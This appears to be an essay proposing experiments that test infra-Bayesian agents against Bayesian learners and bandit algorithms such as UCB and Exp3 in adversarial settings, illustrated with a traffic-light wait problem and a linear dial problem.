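To test the argument from non-realizability, the true environment has to lie outside every hypothesis the Bayesian has, and outside every mixture of them, while still lying inside one of the infra-Bayesian agent's sets. Kosoy's traffic lights suggest a small version. Each day a city divides one minute of red light between the road to the beach and the road to the cinema, and residents then choose where to go. If the beach light is red for $x$ minutes and a share $s$ of residents go to the beach, the average wait is

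$$s\,x + (1-s)(1-x).$$

Suppose the Bayesian has many hypotheses about $s$, all of which treat each day's split as unrelated to that day's lights. It gives all the red time to the road it predicts will be quieter, and expects a wait of at most half a minute. If the residents always take the road with the longer wait, everyone waits a full minute every day. An agent whose law allows any split sets both lights to half a minute, which guarantees an average wait of half a minute. Over 1,000 days, each resident waits 1,000 minutes under the Bayesian and 500 under the other agent.

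But beating this Bayesian would prove little, because a better one would allow the split to depend on the lights, learn that the wait is a fixed function of the setting, and soon find the even division. The experimenter should therefore give both agents' designers the same information and amount of compute, and have them fix their hypotheses before seeing how the residents behave. A fairer test would also replace the single hand-written rule for the residents with a separate search for the rule that does the most damage to each agent.

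The comparison should also include ordinary bandit algorithms, which are hard to beat when there are few arms. Exp3 has a guarantee in that case and, more surprisingly, so does UCB, even though its designers assumed fixed averages. The arm with the best worst case has an expected reward of at least $V^*$ every time UCB pulls it, so with high probability its score (its average reward plus a bonus) stays at or above $V^*$. UCB pulls another arm only while that arm's score is at least as high. If an arm starts well and then turns bad, UCB stops pulling it before its average falls far below $V^*$. The total shortfall is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms, up to logarithms, whatever the adversary does.

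The experiment therefore needs many arms. With 20 junctions and three settings for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and each is an arm. If losses range from 0 to 1, Exp3's bound guarantees an average loss within 0.1 of the best combination's only after about 15 trillion days. To learn faster, a learner has to use what the arms have in common, and a wrong assumption about that can do lasting harm.

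The polynomial-time learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* makes such a test feasible for problems with linear rewards. The traffic example's rewards aren't linear. A one-dimensional case shows how a Bayesian agent could fail on a linear problem. The agent sets a dial $x$ between 0 and 1 and sees an outcome with two parts, $u$ and $v$, where $u^2 + v^2$ is at most 1. The reward is $u + 0.2v$. The average of $u$ is proportional to $x$, with a true coefficient of 0.5, and an adversary controls $v$.

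A Bayesian agent might assume that the reward changes linearly with the dial. It tries $x = 0$, where the adversary sets $v$ to 1 and the reward is 0.2, and then $x = 0.1$, where the adversary makes $v$ as low as possible and the reward is about −0.15. From these two results it predicts a large loss at $x = 1$, so it returns to $x = 0$, where it keeps getting 0.2 and sees nothing that contradicts its belief. But $x = 1$ guarantees about 0.33, because the average of $u$ there is 0.5 and the adversary can take away at most 0.17. A learner that tracks $u$ separately can discover this from the settings it has already tried.

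Here too, a Bayesian agent does well if it models $u$ separately and treats $v$ as noise unrelated to the dial. The comparison should include that agent in versions of the problem with ten or more dimensions. If it does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, the advantage comes from modelling $u$ separately and the set has added nothing. The comparison would also benefit from an uncertainty-averse method from outside infra-Bayesianism. *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) gives one for bandits with independent arms. The method computes an index for each arm and pulls the arm with the best index, so it could serve as a baseline in the small versions of the experiment.

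Each agent should also play against a harmless environment, such as residents who choose at random, to measure what caution loses as well as what it gains. The result would favour sets if the infra-Bayesian learner's average loss against $V^*$ shrank under every adversary the search found, while each Bayesian with the same information stayed below $V^*$ by a fixed amount under at least one of them.
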